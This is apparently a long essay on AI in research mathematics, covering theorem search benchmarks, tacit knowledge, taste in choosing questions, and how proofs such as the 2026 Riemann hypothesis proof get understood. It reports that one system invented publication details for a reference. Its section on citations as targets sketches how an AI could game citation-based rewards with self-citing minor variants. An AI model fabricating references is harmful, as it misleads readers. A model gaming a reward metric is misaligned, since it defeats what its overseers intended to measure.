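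Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, tested a similar search engine, whose 9.2 million theorems come almost entirely from arXiv. A language model first describes each theorem briefly in plain English. In one comparison, searching these descriptions put the right theorem among the first 20 results for 25 per cent of queries, compared with 9 per cent for searching the original formulas.

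For the main test, three mathematicians wrote 111 queries from memory about theorems they knew. The best version of the engine returned the right theorem in its first 20 results for 45 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 20 per cent for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search. When only the first result counted, the engine scored 19 per cent and Gemini 17 per cent. Alexander and colleagues also chose the engine's settings using papers selected to go with these queries, which may have inflated its score. The engine still missed more than half of the theorems, even though the mathematicians already knew that each one existed and roughly how it was stated.

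Searching the literature more often isn't always better. A prover that finds a published method that almost works may keep trying to adapt it, while one that never searches may struggle to prove a lemma published decades ago. Rethlas can search only in its even-numbered rounds of proving and refereeing, which Liu says balances thinking deeply against learning from other people's work. Pharos instead tries every known technique before it looks for new ones. It is hard to say which policy is better without comparing them on the same problems.

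### From finding a theorem to applying it

Lyu and colleagues built their test from published proofs. Each of its 200 questions starts at a point in a proof just before the author cites a theorem. The model gets a summary of the paper and up to five passages from just before the citation. It writes one search query, sees up to 20 results, opens at most one source, and returns a theorem from it. The answer succeeds only if the source supports the theorem and the theorem justifies the next step of the proof. Any suitable source counts, including ones the author didn't cite.

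The table gives results for five of the seven models tested. The last column covers only about a third of the questions, those for which the testers could obtain the author's source and give it to the model.

| Model | Identified what the proof needed | Source supported the theorem | Theorem also justified the next step | Success when given the author's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
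| Grok 4 | 26.5% | 41.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.5% | 24.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 25.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% |

In 83 cases, Grok 4 returned a statement that its source supported, but only seven of these statements justified the next step. The others were often true and on a related subject, but had the wrong conditions or too weak a conclusion. Finding the right paper is only part of the difficulty, since even with the author's own source, the best model succeeded on only nine of 71 questions.

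These scores probably understate what AI systems could do by late 2026. The models predate GPT-6 Astra, and a real researcher would run several searches and open several papers. A language model marked the answers, and a person who checked 42 of the 45 successes rejected three. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2 per cent in the first column is implausibly low for one of the strongest models of its time, so the marks may partly depend on how a model words its answer.

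A prover also often doesn't need the exact theorem an author cited, because it can prove what it needs or take another route. This may help explain how GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten research problems in October.

### Erdős problems with answers in old papers

Erdős problems are easier to look up than a gap in the middle of a proof, because each has a full statement that a paper may answer outright. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report notable partial progress already in the literature on ten problems, besides the ten published solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025. They write that mathematicians had wasted much effort on problems whose answers were already known.

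Eight of the correct answers from Aletheia's run on 700 problems were already in the literature. In three cases, including Problems 397 and 1089, Aletheia worked out a solution and people later discovered an earlier one. In the other five, listed below, Aletheia found the published answer itself.

| Problem | Question, roughly | Where the answer was |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | Can sums of pairs from a very sparse set always cover a set of density zero? | Erdős and Newman, 1977 |
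| 591 | Must every two-colouring of a certain infinite network contain one of two patterns? | Schipperus, 2010 |
| 705 | If points are joined when they are distance 1 apart and there are no short loops, are three colours enough? | O'Donnell, 2000 |
| 992 | How evenly do multiples of a sequence of whole numbers spread out? | Berkes and Philipp, 1994 |
| 1105 | How many colours can a network have without a many-coloured loop or path? | Montellano-Ballesteros and Neumann-Lara, 2005, and unpublished work by Yuan |

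Erdős posed Problem 333 after he had helped prove the theorem that answers it. Even so, the problem attracted attention on social media when people thought GPT-5.2 Pro was the first to solve it.

Eight finds among 700 problems isn't a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other 692 also had answers in print. Even establishing that a solution is new is hard. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine of Aletheia's solutions as new, but only five remained after they and outside experts searched the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, looked for one to Problem 728 and found nothing. But Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the solution, says it closely follows earlier human arguments.

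Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model reproduces something from its training data without credit. They read Aletheia's reasoning on the three rediscovered problems and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions, but a model's reasoning can't show everything it absorbed in training. Checking the proof in Lean can't detect copying either, because Lean only checks whether the proof is valid.

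The references themselves can be wrong. Aletheia found Yuan's unpublished result for Problem 1105 but invented publication details for it. ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes gave Alexander and colleagues the right theorem with the wrong number. In Rethlas's 44-minute proof about algebraic groups, the faulty citation resulted from a rule intended to make citations reliable. Rethlas must quote every outside result in full, but the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. By Liu's account, it avoided reproducing the text and cited a survey's incomplete version instead.

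### Folklore and tacit knowledge

Folklore, the results and warnings that specialists pass on by word of mouth, could mostly be written down, but tacit knowledge is harder to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," gave the example that people can recognise a face among a million others without being able to explain how. An experienced mathematician may suspect that an estimate is too good to be true before finding the mistake. Polanyi thought that apprentices learn such skills from a master's example.

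Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, discuss his ideas alongside three kinds of tacit knowledge distinguished by the sociologist Harry Collins:

- Relational knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. Most folklore belongs here.
- Somatic knowledge depends on the body, as in riding a bicycle, and matters little in mathematics.
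- Collective knowledge comes from taking part in a community. In mathematics it might include a sense of how much detail a proof in a given field needs.

Some knowledge stays unwritten because nobody has a reason to write it down. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes what he considers his best theorem. He thought of it while preparing his last invited conference talk, after he had left academia to found a machine-learning company. He had time only to add an informal remark to the final slide, and was too busy afterwards to write out the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would do it, but now thinks he removed the incentive by claiming the result. The slides would therefore give a system his claim without the proof.

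The theorem Bessis ranks as his second best is in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. The proof took only a few pages, but it assumed hundreds of pages of routine groundwork that he never wrote. He says the hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. The definitions are now in print, and other people supplied much of the groundwork in a 700-page book. But a reader could not learn from the preprint or the book how to sense the next such theorem.

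Emily Riehl's 2025 article in Scientific American gives the best-known example of AI lacking specialist knowledge. Every model she asked wrongly assumed that idempotents behave in weak infinite-dimensional categories as they do in ordinary ones. An idempotent is an operation that has the same effect whether done once or twice, such as rounding to the nearest whole number. In her experience, chatbots' arguments tended to be correct on standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier of research.

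An ordinary category is a system of objects and maps between them, and a map is idempotent if it satisfies a single equation. In an infinite-dimensional category, mathematicians replace equations with explicit connections between maps, then connections between those connections, and so on, so one connection is not enough to show that a map is idempotent. Riehl didn't name the models or give her prompts, and it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 still treat one connection as enough.

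Her example may not involve unwritten knowledge. Specialists have published work on idempotents in these categories, so the models' training data may have included the correct theory. But it would have included far more text about ordinary categories, and the models may have applied the rule for those categories where it doesn't hold.

### Must systems trained on text lack this knowledge?

One simple argument is that language models can't have learned unwritten knowledge, because they learn from text. If so, they will fail wherever research depends on that knowledge.

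Models learn from practice as well as from text, so the argument's premise is too strong. AlphaProof, for example, learned from its own successful searches, and people acquire many tacit skills by practising. But practice on short problems may not teach the skills needed for a long project.

Much folklore also appears in writing. Carl Darby solved Erdős Problem 591 but never published his proof. A 1999 paper recorded that the problem was solved, and about ten years later Rene Schipperus published a stronger result. Until then, a reader could learn the answer from a brief mention but not the reason for it. Lecture notes and forums such as MathOverflow contain many remarks of this sort, and Bessis has now publicly described his slide. A single remark may still have little effect on a model whose training data contains the opposite assumption thousands of times.

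Unpublished ideas might also reach AI systems against their owners' wishes. Some researchers suspect this happened with OpenAI's August results. Liu describes mathematicians who keep their ideas secret until they finish a project because they fear losing them to other people or AI systems. If more people do this, less folklore will reach AI systems.

Another reply is that a system can work out for itself what nobody has told it. This is most plausible when the fact has a short proof or counterexample and something prompts the system to question its assumption. In Liu's example, from the project on tangent classes of matroids, three runs of Rethlas failed on the problem that Danus solved. In the logs, Rethlas confuses closely related notions, such as two versions of K-theory. Liu takes Danus's success as a sign that longer and more careful work can overcome such confusions, but this is one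 problem, and the two systems also differ in design.

Rediscovering what specialists already know can take a lot of work. A specialist who knew that the Grothendieck system's first approach was blocked could have said so in one sentence and prevented six failed ideas.

Conventions can't be derived by logic alone. Of the 63 correct answers that Feng and colleagues confirmed from Aletheia, 50 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, most often because Aletheia had given a technical term a valid but unintended meaning. "Convolution", for instance, can mean either of two operations on sequences, and reasoning about sequences can't show which one an author meant. In this case, though, Bloom's site explained the conventions and the team hadn't passed them on to Aletheia, so the remedy was to supply more text.

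Success in specialist fields is the strongest evidence against the argument. *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents solutions to eight published open problems. Rethlas found the solutions without human intervention, and experts then checked them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes other solutions in algebraic groups and p-adic Hodge theory, a demanding part of number theory. So either these problems didn't need unwritten knowledge, or Rethlas had an adequate substitute for it.

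However, people who publish lists of open problems try to state them so that outsiders can understand them, so these lists favour problems that need little unwritten knowledge. A collection of successes also leaves out the problems that Rethlas failed to solve, and missing folklore might have caused those failures.

### An experiment

Researchers could test these explanations against each other. Specialists in several fields would write questions about facts that their colleagues know but outsiders usually get wrong, as in Riehl's example. Other people would then search papers, lecture notes and forums to separate facts that appear in informal sources from those that appear nowhere. If the researchers used a model whose training data are public, they could check exactly which texts it was trained on.

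The model would answer each question quickly, without search tools, and again after hours of reasoning. It would also try research problems that specialists believe depend on these facts, with the relevant fact supplied for a random half of them. In their pure forms, the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Quick answer, fact in notes or forums | Quick answer, unwritten fact | Unwritten fact after long reasoning | Effect of supplying the fact |
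|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge and needs it | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Many more problems solved |
| The knowledge leaks into text | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Large only for unwritten facts |
| The model can rederive it | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Mostly saves time |
| The model can manage without it | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Small |

The answer is probably a mixture that varies between fields. The researchers would need about 150 facts of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 75 per cent accuracy. Finding 150 unwritten facts would be hard, and publishing the test would put them in writing.

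Tacit skill needs a different test because nobody can turn it into a list of facts. Researchers could show specialists and models the same unfinished proof attempts, ask which ones are worth continuing, and then continue all of them to see whose choices were better.

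## Can AI systems judge which mathematical questions matter?

Research mathematics involves decisions about method, such as which unfinished proof to continue. Somebody also has to decide which questions are worth asking and which results matter. An AI system that could prove every provable statement would still depend on those decisions.

### What mathematicians mean by taste

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy argued that a theorem is serious if the ideas it connects are significant, and that significant ideas are general and deep. His example of a trivial theorem is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals, leaving aside palindromes and numbers ending in zero (8712 is 4 × 2178, and 9801 is 9 × 1089). Hardy thought this would suit a puzzle column but had little to offer a mathematician, because it has no bearing on anything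 else. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is serious by comparison, since every whole number above 1 is a prime or a product of primes.

In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré described mathematical discovery as selection. Anyone can combine known facts in new ways, but nearly all the combinations are worthless. The valuable ones reveal a connection between long-known facts that people had wrongly thought unrelated. He believed that his unconscious mind produced many combinations and that a sense of beauty let only the promising ones reach his conscious mind.

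Terence Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists about twenty qualities that mathematicians may mean by "good", including rigour, elegance, usefulness, depth and taste in choosing goals. Tao doubts that they can be combined into one ranking, and warns that a field can suffer if it pursues only one or two of them. His main example is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every length (such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29). The question could have passed for a puzzle when Erdős and Paul Turán raised it in 1936. Attempts to answer it produced new tools in several fields and helped Ben Green and Tao prove that the primes contain such runs too. Much of the question's value came from this later work, which nobody could have foreseen from the statement alone.

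Taste covers at least three abilities:

- Choosing a question means deciding what to investigate before anyone knows the answer, and often before anyone has stated the question.
- Judging a result means deciding how much a finished theorem matters.
- Sensing that an approach is worth pursuing means deciding how to spend the next hour or year on a question already chosen.

An olympiad does not test whether contestants can choose good questions or judge the value of results. It does slightly test their sense of which approaches to pursue, because they have to decide when to give up on an idea, but a bad decision wastes hours rather than the years it can waste in research. In the much longer Grothendieck project, Li and colleagues found that their system sometimes favoured a sharper result about a special case over a more valuable general one.

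Choosing a question can be a creative act. Gangloff distinguishes conjectures that people reach by noticing a pattern from those they adopt because the answer would lead to another result. By the 1980s, mathematicians suspected that all elliptic curves of a certain type were "modular". Gerhard Frey then proposed that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a curve of this type that wasn't modular. Kenneth Ribet proved him right, so a proof of the modularity conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Frey's insight gave Wiles a new reason to work on an existing conjecture.

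### Rating contest problems

The simplest experiments ask people and models to rate the same problems. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting problems were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person rated 10 problems from a set of 18, based mostly on American school contests. Twelve language models rated the problems too. Depending on the model, the models' average ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. The averages from one half of the people accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. However, 18 problems is a small sample, and one of the problems was the sum 28 + 13. Including an obviously dull problem makes high agreement easier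 to reach.

The reasoning models' ratings for interest may mostly have reflected difficulty. Their ratings for interest and difficulty shared at least 90 per cent of their variation, compared with an average of 47 per cent for people.

Models also wrote their own problems. The researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 people then gave problems from three models average scores of about 60, with no clear difference between the models. But models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best correlation was 0.34, which could be due to chance. This matters for automated research because a system that explores mathematics by itself has to judge its own ideas.

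### Which theorems do mathematicians single out?

Mathlib records some of mathematicians' judgements about which theorems matter. Contributors list the main results of each file, other lists link to landmark theorems, and some theorems have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether these choices can be predicted from the theorem and its proof. Gangloff fitted a formula to measurements such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof and the height of the chain of results beneath it. He also asked a 2024 language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rate each theorem's significance from its statement, with the name hidden.

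The table shows how often each method ranked a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same subfield. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| How people singled out the theorem | Formula | Language model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result of its file | 78% | 76% | 81% |
| On a curated list | 83% | 81% | 87% |
| Has a name | 83% | 77% | 84% |

A single version of the formula worked almost as well for all three groups as separate versions did. It favours theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields, which roughly matches Hardy's "general and deep". Including information about how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the formula.

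No mathematicians did the same ranking task, so the table has no human baseline. A score like this would be useful but limited as a filter for machine-written mathematics. If one theorem in 100 is worth reading and the scores follow bell curves, a ranking that is right 78 per cent of the time could discard nine-tenths of the theorems while keeping about 42 per cent of the good ones. Only about one in 25 of the theorems it kept would be good.

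The closest thing to a human baseline comes from Gangloff's test on 4,244 papers, in which he predicted which of a paper's results later papers would cite. Rankings based on what authors stated in the introduction and whether they called a result a theorem or a lemma placed a cited result above an uncited one 62.5 per cent of the time, so even authors are only modest guides to which of their results others will use. The language model alone achieved 59 per cent.

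Close variants of a theorem are much harder to tell apart. Mathematician Kit Yates gives an example in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. An AI system might prove that the square of a multiple of 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of a multiple of 3 is divisible by 9, and so on for ever. All of these follow from one statement, that if d divides n, then d² divides n². Here the right level of generality is obvious, but in research it often isn't. Gangloff had a model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 singled-out results. With the most trivial variants removed, the language model picked the original 45 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for guessing. The formula did worse once Gangloff removed clues that came from the surrounding text.

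Definitions were even harder to rank. The formula ranked a file's main definitions above others only 61 per cent of the time, and the language model did so 55 per cent of the time. Ranking by later use did better, at 68 per cent, but a definition's form didn't predict how much people would use it. Newer models might do better on all these tests, but they can't observe later use in advance either.

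### Predicting influence and proposing ideas

Other experiments use a paper's later success as the standard. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model saw the titles and abstracts and had to pick the more cited paper, whichever order they came in. Training on these pairs raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on mathematics papers from 80 to 90 per cent, while GPT-5.4 scored 85 per cent without the training. On mathematics papers from 2025, which were newer than the training pairs, the trained model scored 87 per cent, compared with 78 before training. The experiment compared models with each other, so it doesn't show how well a mathematician would do.

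Tong and colleagues then used a judge trained in this way to reward another model for proposing research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its earlier version 81.5 per cent of the time. However, the figure was 73 per cent when the judge giving the reward had not trained on citations. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to write ideas that appeal to language models. Nobody carried out the ideas to test their quality.

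*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers did next. Agents built on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing. The team measured how closely these matched papers published in 2026. Because human papers also differ from one another, the baseline was how closely they matched each other. The agents reached about 26 per cent of this baseline in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas. They matched researchers' choice of problems better than their choice of approaches.

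A system with better taste than today's researchers would also score badly on such a test, because it would choose differently from them. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals lower than the papers, especially for their chance of success, and gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This suggests that the unusual proposals were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed. But at least four of the six models were their developers' smaller or faster ones, and the results may not apply to mathematics.

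### Testing the choice of questions

Mathematics has no comparable test of how well a system chooses questions. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) notes that evaluations of automated research systems mostly measure things like novelty, execution and review scores, and leave out taste in research problems.

Several systems propose conjectures. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) describes agents that start from a published paper, and AI referees that try to reject their conjectures. Each referee has a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps, and looks for evidence that the conjecture is false, already known, easy, or a routine variation. These are good reasons to reject a conjecture, but an arbitrary, difficult question about the digits of an enormous number could pass all four checks. The referee also has to judge whether a strong researcher should spend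 substantial time on the conjecture. This directly addresses whether the conjecture matters, but the judgment is only another model's opinion.

Other systems develop a question and its proof together. *MECA* (2026) presents one that refines each conjecture alongside a mechanism that might explain it. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can revise the question as evidence comes in. On six open-problem cases, the agent's work earned higher review scores than that of the comparison systems. Six cases are too few to show much about taste, and a high score doesn't show that the question was worth asking.

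In a direct test, mathematicians and AI systems would each choose questions in the same field. The organisers would mix the lists so that nobody knew who had chosen which question, give every question the same amount of work, and ask experts ten years later which had led to important mathematics. By then the models would be long out of date. Experts could instead rate the questions straight away, but Szemerédi's theorem shows how much of a question's importance an early rating can miss.

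### Can models learn taste from examples?

Tong and colleagues believe that models can learn taste, citing David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations and lists of important theorems record such verdicts, so a model can learn from them much as a student learns by seeing which questions proved fruitful. Gangloff's mathlib study supports this for finished theorems. When he fitted the formula to earlier versions of the curated lists, it ranked theorems added over the next two and a half years at about the 88th percentile.

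In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) accepts that AI may help find promising questions, but argues that it can't determine what mathematicians should regard as interesting, because this depends on their taste, experience and shared culture. This is a good argument about who has the authority to set a field's aims, but it has little bearing on whether AI can judge which questions serve those aims. A new doctoral student can't decide what number theorists care about either, but may learn it well enough to choose good problems.

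The argument is stronger when a community's aims change. Gangloff's formula favours theorems with long proofs. When a long proof took somebody years, its length was a sign that at least one person thought the theorem worth the effort. AI systems can now write long proofs with little effort, so length may no longer be a sign of this, and a model trained on older choices would then give length too much weight.

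In his earlier paper on creativity, Gangloff makes a different objection, that scoring candidates is easier than deciding what kind of thing to consider. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing turned the work of a clerk following rules into a mathematical object, now called a Turing machine. A scoring system might have recognised how much followed from the definition, but somebody first had to see the clerk's work as something to define. None of the experiments above settles whether AI systems can do this, because the models in them ranked existing work or proposed research within established fields.

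### When citations become the target

Even a good measure of importance can fail once a system optimizes for it. Suppose a mathematician spends a year on a hard question and publishes one paper that earns 15 citations. In the same year, an AI system publishes 12 minor variations on a known theorem, each citing all the earlier ones. Even if nobody else cites them, they have 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 citations between them. Training that rewards total citations would favour the variations.

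Rewarding the average number of citations per paper would stop this trick from working, because the variations average only 5.5 citations each. But the system could then raise its score by writing surveys or choosing crowded topics, which attract citations without answering a hard question. Each new rule leaves other ways to gain citations without doing important work.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gangloff reports that Tao, in a 2026 lecture, called the use of generative AI particularly vulnerable to it, partly because of AI companies' financial incentives. The mathlib formula has the same weakness. It rewards long proofs of short statements, so a system could score well by working out the middle digit of the product of two huge numbers.

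*ReviewGuard* (2026) describes an AI reviewer trained to give higher marks to papers that went on to receive more citations. Such a reviewer might recommend influential papers that human referees would have rejected. But if journals relied on it, authors would have a reason to write whatever it marks highly, and its marks would become less informative.

People respond to such incentives too. Yates argues in Live Science that universities and funders should stop treating publication counts as a measure of quality. AI makes the problem worse because it can produce papers with little effort. Still, Goodhart's law doesn't rule out a model recognizing an important theorem. The danger grows the harder a system optimizes the score, so using a model's ratings to decide what people read first is much safer than training another model to maximize them.

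### The 2026 record

People chose most of the famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026. This is weak evidence that the systems couldn't have chosen well, because hardly anyone asked them to. Companies had good reason to pick famous problems, since mathematicians already agreed that these mattered. *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?* (2025) reports that four leading models showed only a limited ability to formulate new questions or pick promising directions when writing short research papers, but the narrowly defined task also gave them little opportunity to do either.

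There are a few partial exceptions, such as Claude's switch from the Riemann hypothesis to another well-known goal. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the questions in the company's October release. If so, experts could rate those questions alongside ones from human papers without knowing the source. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to disclose every question the model posed, including those left out of the release.

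## Is research finished when a correct proof exists?

At the IMO, a solution has served its purpose once the markers have scored it. Nobody needs to learn from it, because the problem committee already had a solution. In research, a correct proof may be the first that anyone has seen, and other mathematicians want to know why it works and what else its methods can prove. Many of them regard answering these questions as part of the research.

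### Thurston's experience with foliations

William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* is the classic statement of the view that research is not finished when a correct proof exists. Thurston, the Fields medallist who compared contests to spelling bees, thought the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do that. He drew part of his evidence from his own career.

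As a graduate student in the early 1970s, William Thurston worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers much as pages divide a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one about which spaces have foliations. Within a couple of years, people began to leave the field. Mathematicians advised each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought the field still had good questions. He blamed the departures on his papers, which were hard to follow without the right background, and on his assumption that people mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

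When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he focused on explaining his definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. Other people proved many of the results, and the field thrived. This is one person's interpretation of two fields that differed in other ways, but it suggests that a burst of correct theorems can slow a field down.

Thurston also discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was. He thought doubts about the proof's correctness had little to do with the controversy.

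### From the first proof to the right proof

Terence Tao returned to this question in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks readers to assume that AI systems will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and then asks what mathematicians want from problem solving. He starts with a simple goal and revises it four times:

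1. Solve as many unsolved problems as possible. Anyone could pursue this goal by producing wrong proofs, and mathematicians already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email.
2. Verify the solutions too. But a long, verified proof may be one that nobody understands. Bloom's site already had dozens of AI-generated proofs by August, and for many of them no expert had volunteered to vouch.
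3. Communicate the solutions clearly as well. Even a readable proof contributes little if other mathematicians don't take it up.
4. Have the community digest and accept the solutions. This depends on editors, referees and readers, so authors and their tools can't do it alone.
5. Incorporate the solutions into the definitive theory of the field. This is canonicalization, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and joins what students learn.

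Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. The history of equations of degree five shows what it involves. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete proof, about 500 pages long, that no general formula solves them, and most mathematicians ignored it. Abel's 1824 proof took six pages. Students now usually learn the result through Galois's theory of groups.

Mathematicians who solved a hard problem usually used to develop a technique, train students in it and explain it to colleagues as well, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress on those goals too. It has become less reliable because AI systems can now produce proofs without any of this. Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified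 it.

### The theorem economy

Mathematicians mostly reward proving theorems. Bessis describes the profession's unwritten rules, with some exaggeration, as giving no points for definitions, negative points for exposition, and the best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He considers the definitions in his unsubmitted preprint his most innovative work, but he owes his standing to a later paper that used one of those definitions to prove the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field. He calls the self who proved the conjecture a "social parasite" of his earlier self, who wrote the definitions and whom he considers the better mathematician.

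On this view, theorems are the currency of mathematics, but its real product is understanding. If theorems became easy to produce, that could ruin the profession's reward system while leaving much of the real work undone. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes a similar image from Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, in which a city uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone.

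Bessis's argument has two weak points. AI systems might also learn to find good definitions, which would threaten conceptual work as well as the use of theorems to measure it. And the K(π,1) theorem is some of the best evidence that his definition was good, so theorems may measure conceptual work better than he allows.

### Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with a four-page note. He wrote that a full written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later said the figure was a joke and that he hadn't wanted a "slop writeup" attached to the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying,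 "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release the proof without fully understanding it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Tao's rule about expert-level talks would also have delayed publication. But early release let other people start working on the explanation immediately. Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft the next day and expanded it to 265 pages a day later.

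The table shows the main accounts available by the end of November, as McBurnett and Root.cz describe them. AI systems helped produce all of them.

| Account | Length | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's draft | 265 pages | Works through the simplest case but leaves 13 hypotheses unproved |
| Rubinstein's outline | 45 pages | Summarizes the shortened Lean proof |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Lists the steps it takes on trust |
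| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | Follows the argument step by step |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's exposition | 1,687 pages | Follows the argument step by step |
| Luke Sernau and colleagues' compact proof | 76,000 lines of Lean | Proves everything |
| Their more readable version | About 300,000 lines of Lean | Proves everything and comes with a reading guide |

A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer. The more readable Lean version is about four times as long as the compact one. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians can cut the proof to under 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. The two long expositions are already near 1,000 pages, but nobody has fully reviewed them.

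Rubinstein also set out the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz describes one of its central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if its size is less than a million, it must be zero. The proof constructs far more complicated objects with very high divisibility and limits their size. This begins to answer Buzzard, but a full answer would also need to explain why such objects exist and why they constrain the primes so tightly.

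On 29 November the company Axiom announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some other number systems, assuming three published theorems that it had not formalized. If the extension is correct, people and AI systems can build on a proof before anyone has written a full explanation of it. Tao's term "canonicalization" includes both simplifying and generalizing results, and here both began within ten days.

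### Digesting the Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much easier to absorb. Anyone could check it, so mathematicians only needed to work out where it came from. Tao posted what he called a "digestion" of it on his blog. He probably did so within two weeks, because *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) discusses the post and was drafted by 1 August, with barely any changes since. Dozens of follow-up papers appeared in the first week, many written with a lot of help from AI.

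The speed may partly reflect how little there was to understand. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

Tao disclosed that his digestion reported thoughts that an AI system had generated while he was writing the post. Weinreich objects that this is like a novice playing two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, but has only carried messages. The comparison is fair if the person digesting a proof merely passes on the AI's explanation, but not if they question the system until they can explain the argument and use it elsewhere without help.

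### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, a group of Fields medallists published a statement describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and the mathematical community. By late September, 8,000 people had signed it, according to Weinreich.

Tao had described one source of such a conflict three weeks earlier. He wrote in his essay that the AI industry's finances reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote, while mathematicians also need results they can absorb. Authors normally help readers absorb a result by describing their insights and false starts. Users of commercial models often can't do this because the models' inner workings are secret.

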